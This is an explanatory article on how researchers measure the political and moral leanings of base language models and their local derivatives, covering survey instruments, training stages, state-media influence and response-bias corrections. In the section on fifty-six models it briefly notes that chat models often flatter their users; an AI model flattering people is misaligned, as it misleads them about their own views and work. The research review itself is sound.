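# Measuring the political and moral values that base models carry into other cultures

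## Base models, local derivatives and value surveys

A large language model computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so many companies and governments take a model that someone else has released and train it further for their own language and public. A few model families supply most of these starting points, among them Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from the American company Meta. Even before local developers train them further, these models are more likely to give some answers than others to questions such as whether the state should reduce income differences or whether divorce is ever justifiable. Researchers try to measure such leanings with questionnaires that social scientists wrote to compare human populations.

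### How one model becomes many

Training begins with pretraining. The developer assembles a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

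where x_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, helpfulness or politics. The result is a base model, and all it does is continue text. After the opening of an editorial it produces more editorial. After a survey question it may well produce another survey question.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, and then usually have people or other models judge competing replies and adjust the weights to favor the preferred ones. The resulting model often has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. Pretraining can affect answers to value questions through the mix of opinions in the text, and post-training can affect them through whatever the developer rewards or trains the model to refuse.

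Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and continue training, within the terms of the licence. Continued pretraining uses the formula above with different text. Several Japanese companies have built on Qwen this way. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes a typical recipe, in which a company trains a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on Japanese web text, Wikipedia, the Aozora Bunko digital library and private collections. Fine-tuning commonly follows, though companies rarely disclose the details.

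Fine-tuning in the narrow sense uses far fewer examples, typically of the behaviour the developer wants. It can also be very cheap. In the popular method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent of that. Local fine-tuning is either kind of further training when the aim is to suit a model to a particular country or language. A derivative is a model produced by further training on somebody else's release.

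The term "base model" causes some confusion because people also use it for whatever model a derivative started from, which may already be an assistant. This is probably common, since all ten of the most downloaded Qwen models in Ito and Takaguchi's data were Instruct or Chat versions. A derivative of one of those starts with the effects of both the pretraining text and Alibaba's post-training, so a researcher who finds a leaning in it cannot tell from the derivative alone which stage the leaning came from.

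### Which families people build on

On 4 August 2025 Ito and Takaguchi counted 333 Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, with 444 million downloads in total. One small model accounted for 105 million downloads, but only 115 of the 5,125 fine-tuned models in the count descended from it. A larger Qwen model with under a quarter as many downloads had 207 descendants. Downloads are therefore a rather poor guide to which models people build on. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain part of the reason in *The ATOM Report*. Every request to the site's file server counts as a download, including requests from automated test software, while a company that fetches a model once and then serves it to many people also counts only once.

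By Lambert and Brand's own count, Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026 and Llama had 476 million. Their figures on derivatives matter more here. They identify each derivative's parent model from the uploader's tag, and they exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on local machines. By that method, Qwen was the parent of 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had dropped to 11% by February 2026.

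The total number of derivatives is less certain. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, and 82,506 Google derivatives. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives that same month. Hugging Face's next report counted more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language summary, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

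Growth alone would account for only about half of the rise from 5,125 to 151,448 Qwen derivatives in a year. Hugging Face reported 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026, or about 70,000 a year. Most of the rest presumably comes from a broader definition of a derivative. Ito and Takaguchi listed merged models (blends of several models' weights) and quantised ones (copies that store each weight less precisely to save memory) separately from fine-tuned ones, and a broader count includes all three. Quantising a model adds no training, so quantised copies are of little use for studying the effects of local training.

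Most derivatives probably have few users, too. Of all public models on Hugging Face, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on the August report.

Government-backed models build on Llama more often than on Qwen. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, tracks such projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article in Consensus Drift by one of the index's compilers, examines the 50 language models it listed as of January 2026. Seventeen developers had built from scratch, and 23 projects used at least one existing model that their makers named. Some used several, which gives 36 uses in all, including 14 of Llama, 7 of models from the French company Mistral, 6 of Google's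 Gemma and 5 of Qwen. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Taiwan's TAIDE build on Llama, Poland's PLLuM and Bulgaria's BgGPT on Mistral, and the Emirati K2-Think on Qwen. Qwen was gaining one new project per quarter through 2025, but for now Llama is the best place to start when studying what state-backed chatbots have inherited, whereas Qwen is the best place to start for most private builds.

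These counts also miss an unknown number of products. Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence*, a report for the China Media Project, that the permissive licences on Chinese models do not require a company to disclose which model its product runs on. They also describe the sources of demand for local versions. Singapore's digital minister, for example, has argued that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. Developers localise models partly to change their values and cultural knowledge, so it is fair to ask whether they succeed.

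### The questionnaires

In survey research, an item is a single question or statement, and a construct is the unobserved quality that a set of items is meant to measure, such as economic leftism. Studies of models repeatedly use the instruments below, though not all of them began as scientific measures.

The World Values Survey (WVS) started in 1981. In its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, interviewers asked national samples in more than sixty countries and territories some 290 questions on topics including religion, family, work, trust and democracy. The data are free to download, which partly explains why the WVS became the usual human benchmark for models. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced ten of its indicators to two axes by factor analysis, a technique for finding the few dimensions along which many answers vary together. One axis runs from traditional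 to secular-rational values and draws on answers about the importance of God, the qualities children should learn, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on answers about happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, trust in others, and whether order and stable prices matter more than having a say. The "cultural map" shows national averages on the two axes, and researchers often plot a model on it as if it were another country.

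The European Values Study also dates from 1981, and the WVS grew out of it. It runs about every nine years, and its fifth wave shares a large part of its questionnaire with the seventh wave of the WVS, so analysts can pool the two. The European Social Survey began in 2002 and runs every two years. It is known for strict random sampling and careful translation. Its core questions cover political trust, immigration, income redistribution and self-placement on a left–right scale from 0 to 10.

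Most rounds of the European Social Survey also include a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. The items measure ten basic values, such as security, power, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranges these in a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so the theory predicts which scores should rise and fall together. Analysts usually first subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, because some people rate every portrait as similar to themselves. The full questionnaire has 40 items, and a later 57-item version separates 19 values.

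Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on the theory that moral judgement rests on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the first half of its 30 items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. American liberals tend to score high on care and fairness and lower on the other three, while conservatives' scores tend to be more even. Researchers therefore use moral questionnaires to infer political leanings. A 2023 revision has 36 items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

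The Political Compass website has been online since 2001. Visitors respond to 62 propositions on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and receive a position on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Its makers have never published the scoring weights or the evidence of reliability that psychologists would expect of a scale. It is still among the most common tests in research on models' politics, presumably because it is short and familiar and plots the result as a point on a chart.

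Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, show voters which party agrees with them most. Before an election, editors write a few dozen statements on current policy, and parties and voters respond to each. The parties' answers give researchers a benchmark from outside the questionnaire. The drawback is that editors choose statements that divide the parties in one country in one year. A statement about a motorway speed limit separates German parties well but may measure nothing in Thailand.

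### Putting a question to a model

One item in the European Social Survey reads, "The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels." The respondent picks a number from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly).

The simplest method is to give a chat model the statement and the five options, instruct it to reply with the number only, and record the answer. The software draws the answer token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a recorded 2 looks the same whether the model produces a 2 99% of the time or 35%. Researchers can make the answer repeatable by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so even repeated runs don't show how the probability is spread across the options.

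Sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 1 recovers the spread of a model's answers. If the model gives answer k in n_k of N draws, then n_k/N estimates p, the probability of that answer, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). When p is 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points at 100 draws and 1.6 at 1,000. The draws describe one model's distribution for one wording of the prompt, so 100 draws are not equivalent to 100 survey respondents. More draws make the estimate more precise, but they don't show how the model would answer a different wording. Some replies will also be refusals or essays. If a researcher drops them, and the model refuses more often in Chinese than in English, the remaining answers are no longer comparable between the two languages.

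The third method skips the drawing and reads the probabilities directly. The researcher ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probability that the model gives to each of the tokens 1 to 5 as the next one. With made-up numbers, these might be 0.12, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 0.40, because the model has spread the other 0.60 over line breaks, words and everything else that could follow. Dividing each by the total,

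p_k = P(k | prompt) / Σ_j P(j | prompt),

gives 0.30, 0.50, 0.125, 0.05 and 0.025, and an average answer of 2.0. This takes a single pass through the model and has no sampling error.

A base model needs this last method because it does not follow instructions. After the income item, it may continue with another survey question or a paragraph on how the survey was conducted. Too few of its samples contain a usable answer, and those that do are unrepresentative. The model still assigns a probability to each of the five options, whatever it would have written next. Putting a few answered questions before the item can also get a base model to respond in the right format, but the answers in those examples can influence the result.

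Reading probabilities also has weaknesses. If the five options had a combined probability of 0.004 instead of 0.40, dividing each probability by the total would still produce a tidy distribution, even though the model would rarely give any of those answers, so a careful study reports the total. A chat model may open with "I think", in which case the probability of each digit coming first is a poor guide to its eventual answer. Some researchers score the full wording of each option instead of its number, and then have to correct for length because longer phrases are less probable. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which anyone with the weights has but providers of closed models often restrict.

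If the average is 2.0 with the prompt in English and 2.8 with the prompt in Indonesian, the model may lean further right in Indonesian, the translation may have shifted the meaning of "measures", or the model may simply choose the middle of a scale more often in a language it was trained on less. The same doubt applies to any comparison between two models, and whether such comparisons are valid is one of the subject's two main questions. The other concerns a model's value prior, which is the distribution of answers it gives when the prompt names no person, country or role to speak for. When a developer in Jakarta trains Llama on Indonesian text, how much of Llama's prior survives in the derivative? The question of validity has to be settled first, because measuring what survives means comparing the model before and after local training, and a change in how it uses the scale can look exactly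 like a change in its values.

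## What a value prior is and where it comes from

To define a value prior exactly, take a model θ, a value question q with numbered options, and a language l. Choose a set W of prompt wordings that put the question in that language and name no person, country or role. The value prior is the average over those wordings,

π_θ(k | q, l) = (1/|W|) Σ_(w in W) p_θ(k | w, q, l),

where p_θ is the probability of option k, which the researcher estimates by sampling or reads off directly. The average is there because no single wording is neutral. The language is part of the definition because a researcher has to ask in some language, and that choice can affect the answer even if the prompt never mentions a country. Llama therefore has one prior for the income question in English and another in Indonesian. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the distribution someone holds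 before seeing the evidence. Here the missing evidence is about the user.

The same idea works for free-text answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance (support, oppose or neutral) across its answers. The model answers a question such as whether to stop immigration, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies the answer by stance.

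A model can accurately report what a population believes while its own default answers differ. For example, it may correctly answer "What share of Indonesians say that divorce is never justifiable?" but say by default that divorce is often justifiable. It may also be able to argue the conservative side well when a user asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this ability steerability and measure it separately from the default, which can be one-sided even in a fully steerable model. They give a model the same everyday dilemma with no guidance, then with an instruction to follow a principle such as individual autonomy, and then with a request to pick out the answer that fits the principle.

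The prior may not be a stable trait that also shows in what the model does. A model that agrees with redistribution on a questionnaire might also favour poorer applicants when it ranks grant requests, but that needs its own test. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Kharchenko and colleagues that gives some reason for doubt. In that work, models could tell opposing cultural values apart but did not apply them consistently when giving advice, even when the prompt specified a country.

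### Random answers look like moderate ones

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most of the chat models scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre. Rozado called the base-model result inconclusive because those models often failed to answer the questions coherently, so the scores don't establish that pretraining produces a politically neutral model that post-training then moves left.

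A model that answers the Political Compass at random will usually look centrist. Suppose it picks each of the four options with probability 1/4, and the options have illustrative scores of −10, −3.3, 3.3 and 10. The expected score on every proposition is then 0, whether agreement counts as left or right, and the standard deviation is about 7.5. If 31 of the 62 propositions count towards an axis, the standard deviation of their average is 7.5/√31, or about 1.3. On an axis from −10 to 10, the model will therefore land within 2.6 points of the centre about 95% of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces that to 0.8 points, so repeating the test makes the model look more consistently centrist even though its answers are random.

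A model with mild opinions would also score near 0, as would a model that is far left on half the propositions and far right on the rest. Researchers have to look at the individual answers to tell these models apart. A model that answers at random, unlike a moderate one, gives the same four probabilities to a statement and to its opposite. A uniform distribution is still a value prior under the definition above, but it is evidence of moderation only if the answers change with the content of the question. Even then, the model may merely tend to agree, which is a response bias.

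Newer models have this problem too. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate their study with a base model that is neutral on immigration and becomes supportive after post-training. GPT-4o could label replies only "support", "neutral" or "oppose", so it presumably labelled off-topic replies neutral. Some of the apparent change in stance may therefore be the model learning to answer the question.

### The case for pretraining

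Social stereotypes provide the clearest evidence that leanings form early, because researchers can measure them in a base model without asking it a question. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models give to paired sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another as full of diligent people, at more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In the smallest OLMo 2 model, whose developers publish its training data, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through post-training. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped pairing of words was more common in the pretraining text.

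That is good evidence about associations between words, but weaker evidence about political values. A sentence's probability reflects the model's predictions about text, and post-training might change which policy the model endorses without changing those predictions.

Moral concepts also form during pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven pairs of base and Instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral foundations and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes the text. They then calculated a direction for each foundation. The "care direction", for example, is the average activations for care scenarios minus the average for other scenarios. In every base model, Reddit posts that people had labelled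 as being about a given foundation stood out along that foundation's direction, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where the separation was greatest.

Post-training strengthened the separation for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, weakened it for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and had little effect on the 70-billion-weight Llama. When Yu and colleagues added one of the directions to a model's activations, the model's score for the corresponding foundation on the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire moved in proportion in 68 of 70 cases. The study can show that pretraining supplies the concepts but not which side the model takes, because a model needs a concept of authority both to criticise authority and to defend it.

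Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tried to trace a model's answers back to particular documents. They took 26,382 English answers by OLMo-2-32B to moral questions and searched its training data for matching phrases. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 2.8% from post-training, and the rest from an intermediate stage. Almost any search would return mostly pretraining documents, because pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text. Post-training examples make up far less than 2.8% of that text, so they are over-represented among the matches. Only about 3% of the words in the answers overlapped verbatim with the matched text, and Farid and colleagues caution that a match does not establish that a document caused an answer.

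### Chinese state media in the training data

To establish cause, researchers have to change the training text and measure the effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this as part of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature. They started from Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They trained with LoRA on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions.

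GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning. A copy that was no different would give the more pro-government answer 50% of the time. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80% for prompts in Chinese. The other two sets of documents raised it less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no and described the country as a democracy, while the model trained on 64,000 web pages called it an autocratic state. Training on scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

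So pretraining data can shift a value prior, and ordinary instruction tuning in another language does not necessarily undo the shift. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the 80% counts how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers were only very slightly more favourable every time would score 100%. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that later text probably has more influence than earlier text. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they don't claim to know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

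In other studies, they examined whether real training data contain enough state media to matter. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with scripted news or with articles from a Communist Party study app. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them. The proportion can be higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

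If this text affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide the original language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

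The final study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Two GPT models and two Claude models answered 4,941 prompts about these countries in English and in the local language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the country's government and institutions than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, the two sets of answers differed little, or the local ones were slightly more critical. The pattern also appeared when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, and Waight and colleagues replicated it on the newest models available at publication.

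A comparison of countries cannot isolate the effect of state media. Critics of a government may prefer to write in English, for example, or people in countries with a controlled press may write more favourably about their leaders for reasons other than state media. The Llama experiment makes the training-data explanation more plausible but does not show how much of the pattern training data explains. The audit is still strong evidence that language belongs in the definition of a value prior, because the model's answers changed with the language even though none of the prompts assigned it a nationality.

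### The case for post-training

Bhatia and colleagues kept the base models the same and varied the post-training. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach political views. Throughout training, the researchers tested the models on 550 questions covering 11 topics.

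On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The same base model can therefore end up with different priors depending on which ordinary instruction dataset its developer chooses.

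Developers usually follow this with preference training on pairs of competing replies. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage does little to change values, because the two replies in standard datasets tend to take the same stance and differ mainly in style. This seems to me to understate some of their results, since support for climate action rose by 20 points with one algorithm and 27 with another. When they built pairs that differed in stance, the DPO algorithm raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model whose replies already tended to favor it, while PPO barely changed it.

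Post-training also tends to narrow the default. In the standard method, the developer rewards some answers over others while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. For two answers A and B, the ideal result of this training is

odds of A after = odds of A before × e^(β(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take one model that starts with a 50% chance of giving answer A and another that starts with 20%. If β times the difference in reward is 1, they end at 73% and 40%. If it is 5, they end at 99% and 97%. Light training leaves most of the original difference between the models in place, and heavy training almost removes it, along with nearly every instance of answer B.

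Dierking and colleagues observed this narrowing in GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They trained copies of each model towards one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions with two reasonable answers. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training data. Their free-text answers also shifted towards that side.

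The models also became harder to steer. When instructed to take the opposite side, they increasingly gave the trained answer, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted the instruction. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the steerability but left most of the default in place, which supports treating steerability and the default as separate properties. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training data one-sided, so the experiments show what one-sided training can do, but not how much it has affected any released model.

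### American and Chinese models

Comparing finished models from different countries may give some evidence of where priors come from. Negru and colleagues asked two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. They scored the answers on the six cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. When each model answered in its "native" language, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

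That headline comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. This selection guarantees a gap and exaggerates its size, but doesn't determine its direction. The pattern is much weaker when all the relevant statements are included. On acceptance of unequal power, scored from −2 to 2, Qwen (−0.04) and GPT (−0.10) were nearly the same, and DeepSeek (−0.43) was close to Llama (−0.52). DeepSeek also scored highest of the four models on indulgence, although Chinese people score low on it.

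When Waight and colleagues asked about China itself, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. A model can evidently be close to American models on general cultural values but far from them on Chinese politics, so its country of origin is a poor summary of its prior.

Negru and colleagues suspect that post-training explains the differences they found, but all four of their models had been post-trained, so the comparison cannot test this. Rules also require Chinese developers to restrict politically sensitive content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes such restrictions from the biases that models absorb from society through their training data. A refusal or an official-sounding answer could come from either source.

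### Separating the two stages

A cleaner test would put several base models through several kinds of post-training and measure every combination. The average answer of a model with pretraining b and post-training s is then

v(b, s) = m + a_b + c_s + d_bs,

where m is the overall average, a_b is the effect of the pretraining, c_s is the effect of the post-training, and d_bs allows the same post-training to affect different base models differently. If pretraining fixes the prior, the a terms should be large and the c terms small. If post-training fixes it, the reverse should hold.

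Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment changed the pretraining text and kept the instruction tuning constant, so it shows that the a terms are not zero. Bhatia and colleagues show the same for the c terms. Their experiment also has a suitable design for studying pretraining, with two model families and two datasets, but they set out to study post-training and left the contribution of pretraining to later work. The effect sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable, because one is based on which of two answers is more favourable and the other on changes in the probability of a stance.

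The results are easier to reconcile if the relative influence of pretraining and post-training depends on the topic. WildChat and Alpaca both contain examples related to the topics on which Bhatia and colleagues tested their models, and the models moved towards the stances in those examples. The Llama 2 experiment used general-purpose English instructions, and the shift on Chinese politics persisted after training on them. Post-training may therefore dominate on subjects that its examples cover, such as immigration or abortion in English, while pretraining dominates on subjects they rarely cover. When a developer adapts a model for Indonesia, Indonesian politics is probably one of those rarely covered subjects.

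## Whether a score reflects values or a habit of answering

The definition of a value prior assumes that a model's answers reflect its values. If Llama gives a high probability to "agree" after a statement in favour of redistribution, its prior counts as supporting redistribution. But a model may favour "agree", the number 4 or the option labelled A after almost any statement. Survey researchers worried about such response biases in people long before anyone surveyed a language model. Their main defence is the reverse-keyed item, a question on which agreement lowers the score for the value being measured.

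### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, break the answer of respondent i to item j into four parts:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's trait (their position on the construct), b_i is their response bias and ε_ij is noise. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale of economic leftism, "The government should reduce income differences" is forward-keyed and "Taxes on the rich are too high" is reverse-keyed. Left-wing views raise the answer to the income statement and lower the answer to the tax statement, whereas a habit of agreeing raises both.

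Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The forward-keyed items then have a mean of F = θ + b, and the reverse-keyed items a mean of R = 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m.

For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, model A might average 4 on both the left-wing and the right-wing statements. Its trait is then 3 and its bias is +1, which makes it a centrist that tends to agree. Model B might average 4 on the left-wing statements and 2 on the right-wing ones, so its trait is 4 and its bias is 0. A questionnaire with only left-wing statements would give both models a 4, and adding more of them wouldn't help, because A would average 4 on those as well.

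If Llama averages 4 on items where agreement counts as left-wing and an Indonesian derivative averages 3.5, the training may have made the model less left-wing or just less inclined to agree.

With many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows whether they differ mainly in trait or in bias. The trait enters F with a plus sign and R with a minus sign, while the bias enters both with a plus sign, so

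Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²,

where σ_b² and σ_θ² are the variances of the bias and the trait across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in their politics, those who score high on F score low on R, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, the same respondents score high on both, and it is positive. When trait and bias are uncorrelated and the noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance of σ_θ² + σ_b². The correlation is then

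ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²)/(σ_b² + σ_θ²),

and the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation. The sign of ρ is informative even if trait and bias are correlated, since the extra terms in the covariance cancel. The exact share does depend on that assumption.

The model also doesn't account for the ends of the scale. A trait of 4.5 and a bias of +1 should produce a forward mean of 5.5, but no answer can exceed 5. With a forward mean of 5 and a reverse mean of 2.5, the formulas would give a trait of 4.25 and a bias of 0.75, both too small.

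### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain personality questionnaire, to 56 chat models. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models. They presented each of the 300 items in a new conversation at temperature zero. The questionnaire measures five traits, and 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

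Among 20,993 people who took the same test, the correlation between forward and reverse means ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. Among the models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. By the formula above, response bias accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. The models' correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number for every item.

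The cause is unclear. Meyer and colleagues found biases towards both agreement and disagreement, although chat models often flatter their users, which might be expected to make them all agree too much. Pressure to look good is also a poor explanation, because it would push answers towards agreeableness and away from neuroticism, and the decomposition would count that shift as trait rather than bias.

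Bigger models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of weights was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was not statistically significant for any trait. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about ±0.29 to be significant, so size may still have a modest benefit. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for two of the five traits, but still more biased than the average person.

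It is easy to misread the 81–90%. It describes differences between models, so it says nothing about what they have in common. If every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4 and their biases differed slightly, bias would account for all of the variation, and yet it would be true that the models were agreeable. The result is therefore more damaging to rankings of models than to claims such as "chat models lean left". (On this particular questionnaire there was little shared personality to find, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint.)

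Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a lottery task, labelling the risky option A in some problems and B in others serves the same purpose as reverse keying. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers looked less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items but fell to around zero or below on balanced ones. The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method that they tried.

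Neither battery measures political or moral values, but it is reasonable to infer that the result applies to them, since a habit of picking high numbers shouldn't depend much on the topic. The size of the bias probably does vary, though, averaging 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the personality ones. It could be smaller still on values, because developers train models to take or avoid positions on immigration, whereas "I like to go to parties" means little when the respondent is a model.

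Political statements also fit the response model less well than personality items. A moderate may reject both "The state should own all industry" and "The state should abolish welfare". If such a respondent averages 2 on left-wing statements and 2 on right-wing ones, the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of −1, even though the answers are sincere. A researcher applying the decomposition to politics needs statements that are true opposites, and preferably mild ones.

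### Which value questionnaires are exposed

A habit of giving high ratings can raise any score on the Portrait Values Questionnaire, because every item is worded so that a higher rating raises the score for a value. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reproduces several of the items, such as "It's very important to her to show her abilities". The Moral Foundations Questionnaire works the same way. A model that ignores the content and rates everything a 4 gets equal scores on all five foundations, which resembles the even profile of American conservatives.

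A habit of answering can distort some World Values Survey scores more than others. The items on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable all run from "never" to "always", so a preference for high numbers looks like permissiveness. Four economic items ask respondents to place themselves on a scale between two opposing statements. The left-wing statement is at the low end in two items and at the high end in the other two, so a uniform bias cancels in the average of the four. The Political Compass also mixes left-wing and right-wing propositions, but outsiders can't check how much of a bias cancels without the scoring weights.

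Reverse-keyed items help only if researchers score them correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used a Lithuanian workplace survey in which 13 of 68 items are reverse-keyed. It corrected the scoring of an earlier audit by reversing the models' answers to those items before comparing them with people's answers, and the models' ranking changed.

For instruments that measure several values at once, there is a remedy that needs no new items, which is to subtract each respondent's average rating, as analysts already do with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Suppose a model's rating of the items for value v is x_v = θ_v + b. Its average over all the items is θ̄ + b, so

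x_v − x̄ = (θ_v + b) − (θ̄ + b) = θ_v − θ̄,

and the bias disappears. If a model rates power 2, tradition 3 and benevolence 4, its centred scores are −1, 0 and 1. A second model with the same values and a bias of +1 gives ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and its centred scores are again −1, 0 and 1. This works only if the bias really is uniform.

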